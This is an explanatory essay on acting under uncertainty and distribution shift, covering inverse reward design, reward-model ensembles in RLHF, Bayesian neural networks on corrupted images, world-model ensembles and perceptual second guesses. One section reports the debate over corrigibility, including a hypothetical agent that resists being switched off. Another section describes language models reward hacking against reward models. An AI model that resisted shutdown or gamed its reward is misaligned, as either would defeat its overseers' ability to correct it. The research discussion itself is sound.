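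Now suppose the true value of a lava cell is −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability. No training route contains lava, so this value is multiplied by zero whichever proxy Alice writes. Each of the three values therefore keeps its probability of one third, just as "go right" and "get the coin" kept their probabilities in CoinRun.

### What the robot does with the posterior

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the route ξ whose lowest score is highest:

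ξ* = argmax over ξ of ( min over sampled w of wᵀφ(ξ) ).

| True value of the lava cell | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −6 |
| 0 | −4 | −6 |
| +10 | +6 | −6 |
| Average | −4 | −6 |
| Worst case | −14 | −6 |

The literal robot, which gives lava a weight of 0, crosses the lava, while the worst-case planner goes round it. A robot that keeps all three values and maximises expected reward also crosses, because the chance that lava is good cancels the chance that it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights. This is certainty equivalence again, and it holds here because the score is linear in the weights.

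The car in the braking example needed no special aversion to risk, because no possible gain could offset the harm of a collision. Similarly, if the robot split its probability between −10 and 0, the short route would average −9, and an agent that maximizes expected reward would also go around the lava.

An expected-reward agent that can ask questions still benefits from keeping the posterior. If Alice told the robot the value of lava before it chose a route, it would score −6, −4 or +6, for an average of −1.33 instead of −4. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 2.67 in reward for her answer, while the literal robot would give up nothing. The worst-case planner would also give up nothing. Its worst outcome is −6 whether it asks or not, so, like the conservative learner that never tries the side street, it has no reason to find out.

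Worst-case planning also depends on a reference point. If the robot measured every route against the short one, the detour would score +8, −2 or −12, and the robot would cross the lava to avoid the worst case of −12. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the average features of the training routes worked best. They also found that taking the worst case separately at each step was much more robust. A single sampled set of weights then has to assign low reward to only one terrain, not to all of them at once.

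### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The paper compares a robot that took the given reward function literally with one that inferred a posterior over reward functions and planned for the worst case, and measures the share of runs in which each entered lava.

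In two versions, the robot had a ready-made indicator for each terrain. One version added lava at test time. In the other, the robot had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. Alice's reward could have relied on either sensor, so the inferring robot headed for the target that both sensors identified.

The two harder versions had no lava indicator. The robot observed each cell as 50 numbers drawn from a normal distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either fitted a linear reward to 1,000 example cells or trained a classifier on the three known terrains and used Alice's rewards as weights on its outputs.

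The inferring robot avoided lava much more reliably than the literal one when it had terrain indicators, and the pattern was nearly the same when it planned from the raw numbers. The paper plots the rates without stating them. Both robots did worse with the classifier, which had to label lava as dirt, grass or target and was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. The inferring robot also had to recover its uncertainty from the classifier's output. As with the CoinRun agents whose features did not show the coin, the planner can only be uncertain about differences that appear in its inputs.

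The measure favours caution because the only new terrain was harmful, so a robot that avoided all new terrain would have scored perfectly. The experiment also did not include a robot that kept the posterior and maximised expected reward, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the posterior and how much from risk aversion.

### Separating uncertainty from caution

An experiment by Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, comes closer to separating the two. The uncertainty is about the chance of a crash, not the reward. A car plans a drive from a fixed log. The short route crosses three hazard cells, each with a crash risk of roughly 10%, so about 27% of drives on it end in a crash. Even so, its average reward is better than that of the safe detour. The researchers varied how many times the log records each hazard cell.

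| Agent | Crash probability it uses | What it optimises | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | the frequency in the log | average reward | always takes the short route |
| Risk-averse point estimate | the frequency in the log | average of the worst outcomes | takes the short route while the log has few observations of the hazard |
| Risk-averse with a credal set | every plausible value | average of the worst outcomes, at the worst plausible value | never crashes |

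If the log contains no crash, the second agent estimates a crash probability of zero and plans as if a crash were impossible. If the true risk is 10%, 59% of logs with five observations of a cell contain no crash. The third agent keeps a *credal set*, which contains every crash probability that makes the log at least α times as likely as the best estimate does. With α = 0.05, the set includes probabilities up to 45% after five observations without a crash, and up to 6% after fifty.

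The last two agents have the same attitude to risk, so the credal set accounts for the difference between them. The comparison lacks an agent that keeps the set but judges routes by average reward. Given a long enough log, such an agent would take the short route, which would be right by its own standard. The comparison also favors caution because the detour is always safe. Löhr and colleagues tested their method on a task where caution could hurt performance, classifying tissue images under increasing corruption. Their method matched or beat its rivals on the worst losses at every severity. Its average loss was slightly higher under mild corruption and lower under severe corruption.

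### Reward models for language models

Developers often train a language model against a *reward model*, a second network that learns from people's judgements to score answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a source of distribution shift, because the reward model learns from the original language model's answers but then scores answers from a model that training keeps changing. The language model may then find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

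An ensemble of reward models keeps several hypotheses about the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of combining their scores r approximate or are special cases of one formula,

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where β now sets how pessimistic the combination is. At very high β it gives the average score, and as β approaches zero it gives the lowest. Suppose four models give an answer 2 and a fifth gives it −3, while all five give another answer 0.8. The first answer has the higher average, 1.0, but its combined score falls to 0.78 at β = 10 and to −1.42 at β = 1, so a pessimistic rule picks the second. Averaging corresponds to the robot that maximised expected reward. It cancels some individual errors but makes no allowance for disagreement.

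Neither rule helps if all the models make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the variance of the average error of J models as

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

where σ² is the variance of each model's error and ρ the average correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, five models bring the variance down to 0.6σ² and a hundred only to about 0.5σ². They also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, because scores that are all too high by the same amount look exactly like scores for a better answer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a matching result for training, in which a larger ensemble converges on the intended reward if its members are unbiased and on the wrong one if they share a bias.

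Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a penalty for unfamiliar answers under an explicit distribution shift. A language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. The researchers trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They subtracted the network's prediction error, a measure of unfamiliarity, from the reward. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers when the reward model picked from 512.

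| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder maths) | BigBench-Hard (other kinds of reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three sets, and on the two unfamiliar ones it worked best without the reward model. These results are good evidence for caution about unfamiliar answers, but weaker evidence for keeping several hypotheses about the reward, because the penalty doesn't include any such hypotheses. Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong and badly formatted answer first out of 1,000, and adding the penalty moved it to 996th.

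### Hypotheses that leave out the truth

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a prior that gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their rewards are linear in the features, so if the robot saw each terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would capture what Alice wanted. They also assume that the designer's mistakes follow a simple pattern with no systematic bias. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops the restriction to linear rewards and requires only that approximate Bayesian inference be feasible, but the true reward still has to be among the candidates.

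One reply is to make the set of candidates very large. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst of all rewards that have a correlation r with the proxy on the situations a trusted reference policy visits. They prove that the true reward improves on the reference policy's by at least

r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²),

measured in standard deviations of the true reward. Here g is the new policy's gain on the proxy, also in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the situations it visits differ from the reference policy's. With r = 0.8 and g = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2 when χ² is 2. When χ² is 5 it becomes −0.4, so the same gain on the proxy could hide a loss. Their method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one, ORPO, in five simulated environments. But the guarantee covers only policies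 that stay where the reference policy goes. Elsewhere the candidate rewards can be arbitrarily bad, so the agent has to treat everything new as lava.

### When novelty is harmless

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this objection themselves: a risk-averse robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Yu and colleagues make a similar complaint about an earlier safeguard for language models, which keeps the chosen answers close to the model's usual ones and so rejects some better answers.

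Trying new things is not a safe way to learn about them if one mistake can be ruinous. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can act on each input or abstain. Abstaining earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. An agent that acts on the first input, whatever it is, can have an infinite expected shortfall. Plaut assumes that similar inputs lead to similar outcomes, which gives an agent reason to learn from slightly unfamiliar inputs and abstain on very unfamiliar ones. The assumption would not help if a lava field looked like red clay, because similar inputs would then lead to very different outcomes.

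Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect asking the designer questions to be the better remedy, which fits the value of 2.67 for Alice's answer. Armstrong and colleagues had some success with a single question in CoinRun, where averaging two candidate rewards had already helped. The assistant in *AssistanceZero* (2025) keeps uncertainty on a much larger scale, since it has to infer which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ structures a person wants in a building game. In a study, human players needed significantly fewer actions with its help than alone. An agent can therefore be useful while uncertain about the goal, though this study did not test whether the uncertainty protects it under distribution shift.

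### When the agent has learned all it can

A further objection concerns agents that can learn almost everything people's behaviour can teach them. Some researchers hope that an agent with an uncertain goal will let people switch it off. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* explains why using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person knows the reward and the agent has to infer it. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Acting at once and switching off both have an expected value of 0, but proposing the plan and letting the person veto it has an expected value of 0.5. Once the agent knows what the plan is worth, however, it gains nothing by proposing it and is indifferent between doing so and acting at once.

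Eliezer Yudkowsky and his organisation, MIRI, call the resulting difficulty the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an agent that assumes people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, someone lunges for the off switch, so it rules out that option. Guessing between the other two would achieve half the possible value on average, so the agent should accept being switched off if people could achieve more than half without it. But it would do better still by resisting shutdown, finding out which of the two people want, and making that. If people want neither, the agent resists them in pursuit of the wrong goal.

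Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley research centre behind much of this work, replied that the example works only because its prior rules out every goal except three kinds of office supplies. He argued that an agent will act cautiously and ask permission while it can still learn. If its final goal were slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably be much better off than without it. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It then maximises the average of the goals it still considers possible, and he expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule anyone can now write down. An agent that foresees this also has a reason to resist from the start.

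Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human goals that no evidence would correct. On the small map, this could happen if the robot considered only 0 and +10 as values for lava. The short route would then score at least −4 and the detour −6, so even the worst-case planner would cross. Asking Alice would not help, because her answers could only shift probability between two values that both favour crossing.

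## Bayesian neural networks that do worse than a single network under shift

A prior can mislead a robot about lava by excluding the truth, but it can also do harm by allowing too many possibilities. Bayesian neural networks are the best-studied example of the second problem. They keep many settings of their weights instead of one, and many researchers expected this to protect them under distribution shift.

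An ordinary network uses only the MAP estimate of its weights w. A Bayesian neural network takes the probability p(y | x, w) that each setting of the weights gives to label y for input x, and averages over all settings, weighted by their posterior probability after training on data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

This is called model averaging. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers sample weight settings and average their predictions. Most use approximations to the posterior that need little computation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) approximates the posterior much more accurately but needs an enormous amount of computation.

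### Better on clean images, worse on damaged ones

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used 512 specialised chips to draw 720 networks by HMC, which took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data. The single network used for comparison took 500 passes. All the networks had the same design and learned from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They were tested on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and on CIFAR-10-C, which applies noise, blur, fog, pixelation and other damage to those photographs at five intensities. This is covariate shift because the damage changes the photographs but not their correct classes.

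| Method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Average accuracy on corrupted images | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 12.4 |
| Bayesian network, sampled by HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 18.7 |
| Ensemble of 50 separately trained networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 11.5 |
| Bayesian network, cheaper sampler (SGLD) | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.5 |

The Bayesian network's six-point lead disappears on damaged images, and the two networks tie when their scores are averaged over every kind of damage. In one of the bad cases, the most heavily pixelated images, the Bayesian network scored 44%, against 69% for the single network. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) set out to explain this gap in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*.

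Izmailov and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. These are their results for a fully connected network, in which every pixel feeds into every neuron of the first layer.

| Test images | Single network | Bayesian network (HMC) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Random noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
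| Changed size | 77.6% | 69.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| Outlines only | 68.0% | 63.3% |

They also tested a convolutional network. With one choice of prior, the Bayesian version did no better than random guessing on brightened or foggy digits, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy. When they moved the convolutional networks from MNIST to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the Bayesian version scored nearly 20 points below both the single network and the ensemble. The fully connected networks all did about equally well on SVHN. Under a milder shift, from CIFAR-10 to photographs from another collection, the Bayesian network beat the single network but not the ensemble.

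This comparison is close to a fair test of the hypothesis, because the two networks differ mainly in whether they keep the posterior. It leaves out data augmentation, the usual practice of adding flipped or shifted copies of the training images, because augmentation is hard to fit into the Bayesian formula. Both networks might do better under shift with augmentation.

### Pixels that never light up

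The corner pixels of MNIST images are black in the whole training set, so their value is always zero. A weight on such a pixel is always multiplied by zero and cannot affect any training prediction. Write v for that weight and r for all the others. If the prior treats them as independent, then

p(v, r | D) ∝ p(D | r) p(r) p(v).

The data appear only in the term for r, so the posterior for v is the same as its prior. MAP training picks the most probable v, which is zero under the usual bell-shaped prior, so noise in a corner pixel doesn't affect the single network's output. Each network sampled from the posterior multiplies that noise by a random number and passes the result on.

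A single neuron can illustrate the damage. Suppose the digit's pixels contribute 1 to its input, a value determined by training. Each lit corner pixel adds its own weight, which the prior draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The neuron outputs its total input, or zero if the total is negative, as in most networks. With n lit corner pixels, the total has mean 1 and standard deviation √n.

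| Corner pixels lit | Output of the single network's neuron | Average output over the sampled networks | Sampled networks in which the neuron outputs zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 16% |
| 9 | 1 | 1.76 | 37% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.51 | 46% |

If the next layer treats an output above 1.5 as a sign of an 8 and anything lower as a 3, nine lit corner pixels are enough to turn the average answer from 3 to 8. The noise survives averaging because the neuron sets negative totals to zero and keeps positive ones. Without this cut-off, the random weights would cancel and the average would stay at 1. Izmailov and colleagues prove that linear Bayesian models do not have this problem for this reason. Their average prediction equals the MAP prediction, and only their uncertainty grows on unfamiliar inputs, as it should.

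Zero is the right weight for the corners because they contain no information about the digit. The single network ignores them because its prior happens to peak at zero, not because it learned this from the data. When Izmailov and colleagues removed the pull towards zero and started training from larger random weights, the single network also did worse on most kinds of damage.

In Lavaland, the lava indicator stayed at zero throughout training, and giving it a weight of zero sent the literal robot across the lava. Ignoring such an input is therefore safe only if the input is irrelevant, and the training data cannot show whether it is.

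### Inputs that always move together

Few real datasets have inputs that are always zero, but many have inputs that depend on one another. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equally bright in every training image, and fitting the data requires their weighted sum to be 1 when both have brightness 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data. MAP training penalises large weights, so it sets both to 0.5. The Bayesian network samples pairs such as 1.5 and −0.5, or −0.5 and 1.5. All three pairs give the same sum as long as the pixels match. If noise changes their brightnesses to 2 and 0, the MAP sum is still 1, but the sampled pairs give 3 and −1.

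Izmailov and colleagues prove the general version. If every training input satisfies a linear equation

c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ = c₀,

then the matching combination of a first-layer neuron's weights and its constant term b,

c₁w₁ + … + cₘwₘ − c₀b,

keeps its prior distribution, and MAP training sets it to zero. For convolutional networks, the equation has to hold within every small patch that a filter covers.

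Two checks on MNIST support this. Along directions in which the training images hardly vary, the Bayesian network's sampled weights matched the prior almost exactly, while the single network's MAP weights were close to zero. When the researchers added noise along the 50 directions in which the images vary least, the Bayesian network deteriorated while the single network was barely affected. With noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

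The theory also predicts which kinds of image damage should make Bayesian networks perform worse. Random noise, which breaks the relations between neighbouring pixels, was among the worst for them. Moving a digit sideways leaves small patches looking much as before, and Bayesian convolutional networks performed well on digits moved this way. It is less certain that the theory explains the results on pixelated photographs, because the direct checks used digits and noise.

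A small training set should cause the same problem, because a few images will satisfy many equations by coincidence. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian network scored 53.4% on ordinary test digits, while the single network scored 66.4%. With 1,000 training digits, they scored 90.3% and 90.2%. These results fit poorly with the idea that keeping uncertainty matters most when data are scarce, which LEEP's results on video games had supported. However, LEEP combines separately trained policies and does not sample weights from a prior.

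### Changing the prior

If the prior is at fault, a better one should help. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior called EmpCov for the first layer's weights. It is a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

αΣ + εI,

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, I the identity matrix, α sets the scale and ε is a small positive constant. Weights may vary freely along directions in which the inputs vary, and hardly at all along the others. A corner pixel has zero variance, so its weight gets a variance of only ε. With ε = 0.0001, a hundred lit corner pixels would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the example neuron instead of 10, and its average output would stay at 1.00.

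EmpCov raised the accuracy of the convolutional network on noisy digits from 32.7% to 58.3%. It also brought the Bayesian networks roughly level with ensembles of ten for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10. EmpCov changes only the first layer's prior, so these gains are good evidence that the prior caused much of the original failure. On photographs with altered contrast, however, the Bayesian network still did worse than the single network.

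It also did little for brightened or foggy digits, which cause a different problem. If every pixel becomes brighter by c, a filter's output shifts by c times the sum of its weights. For example, if the weights sum to 0.6, the output shifts by 0.86 when the image brightens by 1.44, the average change in the brightness test. A second prior, SumFilter, pushes the sum of each filter's weights towards zero. With it, the Bayesian convolutional network matched or beat the single network on all but two kinds of damage to MNIST.

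Both priors encode a guess that the new variation a shift brings will be meaningless. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) instead use a prior that depends on the new inputs as well as the training inputs, and that raises uncertainty where the two are far apart. They report much better uncertainty estimates under shift. An agent that might meet lava needs this kind of prior, because it flags unfamiliar inputs so that the agent can respond to them, whereas EmpCov protects the prediction by ignoring what is unfamiliar.

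One test in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* supports keeping uncertainty. In each MNIST training image, the researchers added ten pixels that revealed the correct label, then tested on digits without that signal. The single convolutional network scored 48.6%, the Bayesian one 64.3% and the ensemble 73.0%. As in CoinRun, two rules fitted the training data, and a network that commits to one setting of its weights can end up relying on the shortcut. Using the EmpCov prior barely changed the Bayesian network's score (64.4%), because the added pixels varied a great deal in training. The scores were much closer with the fully connected network: 88.7% for both the single network and the ensemble, and 90.8% for the Bayesian one.

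### Why ensembles escape

The ensembles of ten networks did better than the Bayesian networks on most kinds of damage, though they also keep some uncertainty. Each member is a MAP solution, so training has pulled its weights on unused inputs to zero. The members differ because they started from different random weights and settled on different ways of fitting the data. An ensemble therefore averages over several solutions but discards the uncertainty about unused inputs that hurt the Bayesian networks.

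Several approximations to the posterior that need little computation avoid this problem for similar reasons. SWAG collects weights from the end of ordinary training, by which time the unused ones have shrunk. Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own independent spread, so it cannot represent the way weights compensate for each other. It scored 62.5% on noisy digits, between the HMC network and the single one, and 68.9% on brightened digits, higher than both. *Bayesian 3D Steerable CNNs* (2026) reports that a variational network trained on clean data to recognise three-dimensional shapes scored 81.8% under the heaviest noise, against 75.7% for its ordinary counterpart.

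So less faithful approximations can be more robust, but HMC itself may not have been faithful either. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the networks from the 512-chip experiment. HMC had drawn them in three separate runs, which should give nearly the same predictions if each run covers the posterior. The three runs agreed on 90% of ordinary test images but on fewer than 60% for some kinds of damage. Random resamples of a single run agreed on more than 94%, so chance does not explain the difference. Sharma and colleagues conclude that even these runs did not represent the posterior faithfully.

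This weakens any claim about exactly how badly the true posterior performs on damaged photographs. The corner-pixel problem remains, because it follows from the formula for the exact posterior, and even a perfect sampler would produce the random corner weights.

### Accuracy and confidence

All these scores measure accuracy, but a network that is often wrong may still be useful if its confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a wrong label loses 10 points and asking a person loses 2. A user who trusts a network that is right 69% of the time but always reports 95% confidence would never ask, and would lose 3.1 points per image on average. With a network that is right 44% of the time and reports 44% confidence, the user would always ask and lose 2.

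The HMC networks were somewhat better than the ensemble at recognizing unfamiliar images. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* tested how well each method's confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from images in other datasets. The score was how often a method ranked an image from another dataset as less familiar than a CIFAR-10 image. The HMC network scored 0.857 on one dataset and 0.881 on another, while the ensemble scored 0.853 on both. Methods designed for this task did better, reaching 0.991 on the second dataset.

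A network is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. In the smaller CIFAR-10 tests, the Bayesian networks were better calibrated than the single network on average, but much worse than ensembles when the images were heavily damaged. On the most heavily pixelated images, they were worse calibrated than even the single network. Their confidence on those images was too high for their low accuracy, so they could not have relied on asking for help in the way the example suggests.

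### Recent comparisons

Since then, researchers have mostly compared single networks with ensembles and approximations that need less computation, because HMC is impractical for most uses. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) provide an unusually broad comparison on natural shifts in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*. They trained networks to identify sleep stages in recordings from ordinary laboratory mice, then tested them on five other groups that differed in genes, laboratory or species. The table gives F1 scores for two network designs. The F1 score accounts for both missed and false detections, and perfect labelling scores 100.

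| Method | First design, familiar mice | First design, shifted groups | Second design, familiar mice | Second design, shifted groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single MAP network | 89.7 | 76.0 | 90.5 | 77.1 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 90.5 | 79.6 | 90.8 | 77.4 |
| SGLD | 91.7 | 80.6 | 91.2 | 78.7 |
| Ensemble of ten | 91.7 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.7 |
| Ensemble of ten with SWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | 91.9 | 78.9 |

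Keeping uncertainty helped more under shift than on familiar mice, as the hypothesis predicts. The single network's scores varied by several points either way between training runs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. One approximation, which kept uncertainty only about the last layer's weights, matched the single network's results to the reported precision.

Sørensen and colleagues also tested whether the networks could set aside the recording segments they were likely to get wrong. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, the error rate on the segments kept fell from 5.4% for the single network to 2.6% for the ensemble with SWAG in the first design. In the second, it fell from 5.5% to 3.6% with the plain ensemble. But model averaging did not make the uncertainty estimates more useful for finding segments on which two human experts disagreed.

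*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on the damaged photographs of CIFAR-10-C at the highest intensity of damage.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Calibration error, ordinary images | Accuracy, heavy damage | Calibration error, heavy damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 |
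| Dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 |
| Ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 |

Dropout switches off random parts of one network and averages repeated predictions. BatchEnsemble's members share most of their weights to save memory. Zamyatin and colleagues found in a smaller test that these members were nearly identical, which explains why BatchEnsemble performs like a single network. The full ensemble cuts calibration error by about a third but gains less than two points of accuracy. If all its remaining error is overconfidence, it reports about 78% confidence but classifies 57.5% of the images correctly. An agent acting on those probabilities would still take too many risks.

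Ensembles had smaller or mixed benefits in other tests. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), ensembles that classified graph data raised the probability of the correct answers by less than 1%, compared with roughly 20% in standard image tests. They did no better under covariate shift. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that an ensemble gave the true values the highest probability under shift in tables of numerical data, but a single network was better calibrated on one of the two datasets.

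Adjusting a single network's confidence after training is no substitute for retaining uncertainty. The usual method, temperature scaling, softens every prediction by the same factor. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested it on satellite-image models under heavy cloud, and it left one group's average calibration error at 0.40. Ensembles reduced the error somewhat. Replacing the last stage with a Gaussian process, which keeps a distribution over possible functions, roughly halved the error at similar accuracy but worsened calibration on clear images.

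### World models that drift back to the familiar

Ensembles have a further weakness when an agent uses them to plan. A *world model* is a network that predicts what will happen next, so an agent can practise on its predictions. Designers often train several predictors and treat disagreement between them as a warning that the predictions are unreliable. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested that warning in Dreamer, a widely used design that compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how the state will change.

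They used four simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole and making a figure run, and trained five predictors of the next internal state. From each training run they picked the ten starting states with the least disagreement and the ten with the most. The model then predicted 50 steps ahead without new images. To measure the real error, they decoded body positions from the predicted internal states, replayed the same actions in the simulator and compared the decoded positions with the simulator's.

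When predictions started from familiar states, disagreement among the five predictors stayed low while the error grew. When they started from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the same low level, and the error also grew. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the predictions drifting towards internal states that were common in training. For example, if a running figure starts to fall, the model may predict that it recovers its stride. All five predictors will then agree about the next step of a normal run, even though the real figure has fallen.

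By contrast, when a comparison model that worked from direct measurements of the body began from an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its predictors disagreed strongly, so the disagreement correctly signaled a problem. The evidence for the drift is weaker than the evidence for the growing error, because it comes from two-dimensional plots of selected runs. Some of the measured error may also come from decoding the body positions.

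The drift matters for decisions because the agent tends to do well in the familiar states. Dreamer's predicted rewards were systematically higher than the rewards the same actions earned in the simulator. An agent that avoids plans with high disagreement would accept many plans whose reward is overestimated.

Giving the model a new image at every step largely corrected the problem. Its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones. But an agent that takes a new image only when its predictors disagree would often not take one.

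## People asked for a second guess about what they saw

Researchers can inspect a neural network to see whether it kept information about alternatives to its answer, but with people they usually have to infer this from behaviour, for example by asking for a second guess. If people whose first guess was wrong do no better than chance on the second, they have kept nothing useful about the options they rejected.

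Psychologists have asked for second guesses since at least 1961, when Swets, Tanner and Birdsall had observers say at which of four moments a faint target had appeared. *Contrast discrimination* (Solomon, 2007) describes the competing theories. If a weak signal either crosses a threshold or leaves no trace, an observer who errs saw nothing, and the second guess is luck. According to signal detection theory, every option produces some sensation, blurred by noise, so when the first guess is wrong, the right option will often have produced the second-strongest sensation. Second guesses beat chance in the 1961 study, but later studies had mixed results. In Solomon's own test with faint targets, two observers again beat chance, while the third, Solomon himself, guessed as if there were a threshold. In *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory*, five people felt for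 a weak stimulus in one of three intervals. After a wrong first choice, their second was right 67% of the time, against 50% by chance.

In these experiments, each option was a separate moment or place. *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020) instead examines competing judgements of a single picture.

### Which colour was most common?

In the first experiment, 32 people saw a grid of 49 coloured circles for half a second. One colour filled 16 circles and three others filled 11 each, and the task was to name the most common. In some blocks of trials, people chose among all four colours. In others, they chose between the correct colour and one of the other three, and saw these two options only after the grid had gone.

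Yeon and Rahnev compared two models of how people get from the picture to an answer. Both assume that, for each colour, the picture produces a noisy level of activity in the sensory parts of the brain, and that the colour with the highest level is the best guess. In the *population model*, the decision uses all four levels. In the *summary model*, it uses only the strongest colour and its level. The researchers estimated the activity levels from the four-colour blocks, where the two models always give the same answer, and then predicted the two-colour scores without adjusting anything further.

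Suppose white is the most common colour and the options are white and green. If either option produced the highest activity, both models choose it. They differ only if blue or red produced the highest activity. The population model then compares the activity for white and green, while the summary model retains only the colour with the highest activity and has to guess at random.

| Where the correct colour's activity ranks | Chance that the population model is right | Chance that the summary model is right |
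|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Third | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1/3 |

In the second row, the strongest colour is the other option a third of the time, and both models get it wrong. Otherwise the population model is right, and the summary model is right half the time. In the last row the full distribution does harm, because every wrong colour looks stronger than the right one. Overall, the population model's advantage is

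⅓ [P(correct colour ranks second) − P(correct colour ranks last)],

which is positive because the correct colour comes second more often than last.

The summary model's score can be estimated with simple arithmetic. People chose correctly among four colours 69.2% of the time. Adding a third of the remaining 30.8% gives 79.5%, close to the fitted model's 79.7%. The strongest colour was missing from the options on only about a fifth of trials. On those trials, the population model would be right a little over 70% of the time and the summary model 50%.

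| Experiment | Correct with all options | Correct with two options | Population model predicted | Summary model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: four colours, 32 people | 69.2% | 78% | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| 2: six symbols, 10 people | 50.5% | 71.6% | 77.5% | 70.1% |
| 4: three directions of motion, 11 people | 77.4% | 83.7% | 85.9% | 83.1% |

The second experiment used symbols such as # and %, with 14 of the most common symbol and 7 of each of the others. Each person completed 3,000 trials. The fourth experiment used three sets of dots that slid across one another in directions 120 degrees apart, and one set had more dots than the others. Direction varies continuously, so the activity should form a curve with three peaks, and the task was to find the tallest.

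The summary model fitted the results better than the population model in all three experiments, and for 26 of 32, 9 of 10 and 9 of 11 people. In the first two experiments it also fitted better than models that keep the two or three strongest options. In the first experiment people scored below the summary model's prediction, so something besides dropped alternatives must have lowered their scores. It may also explain part of their larger shortfall from the population model. In the other two experiments, people's scores were about a fifth of the way from the summary model's prediction to the population model's, so they may have kept a little information about the alternatives.

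### Guessing again after an error

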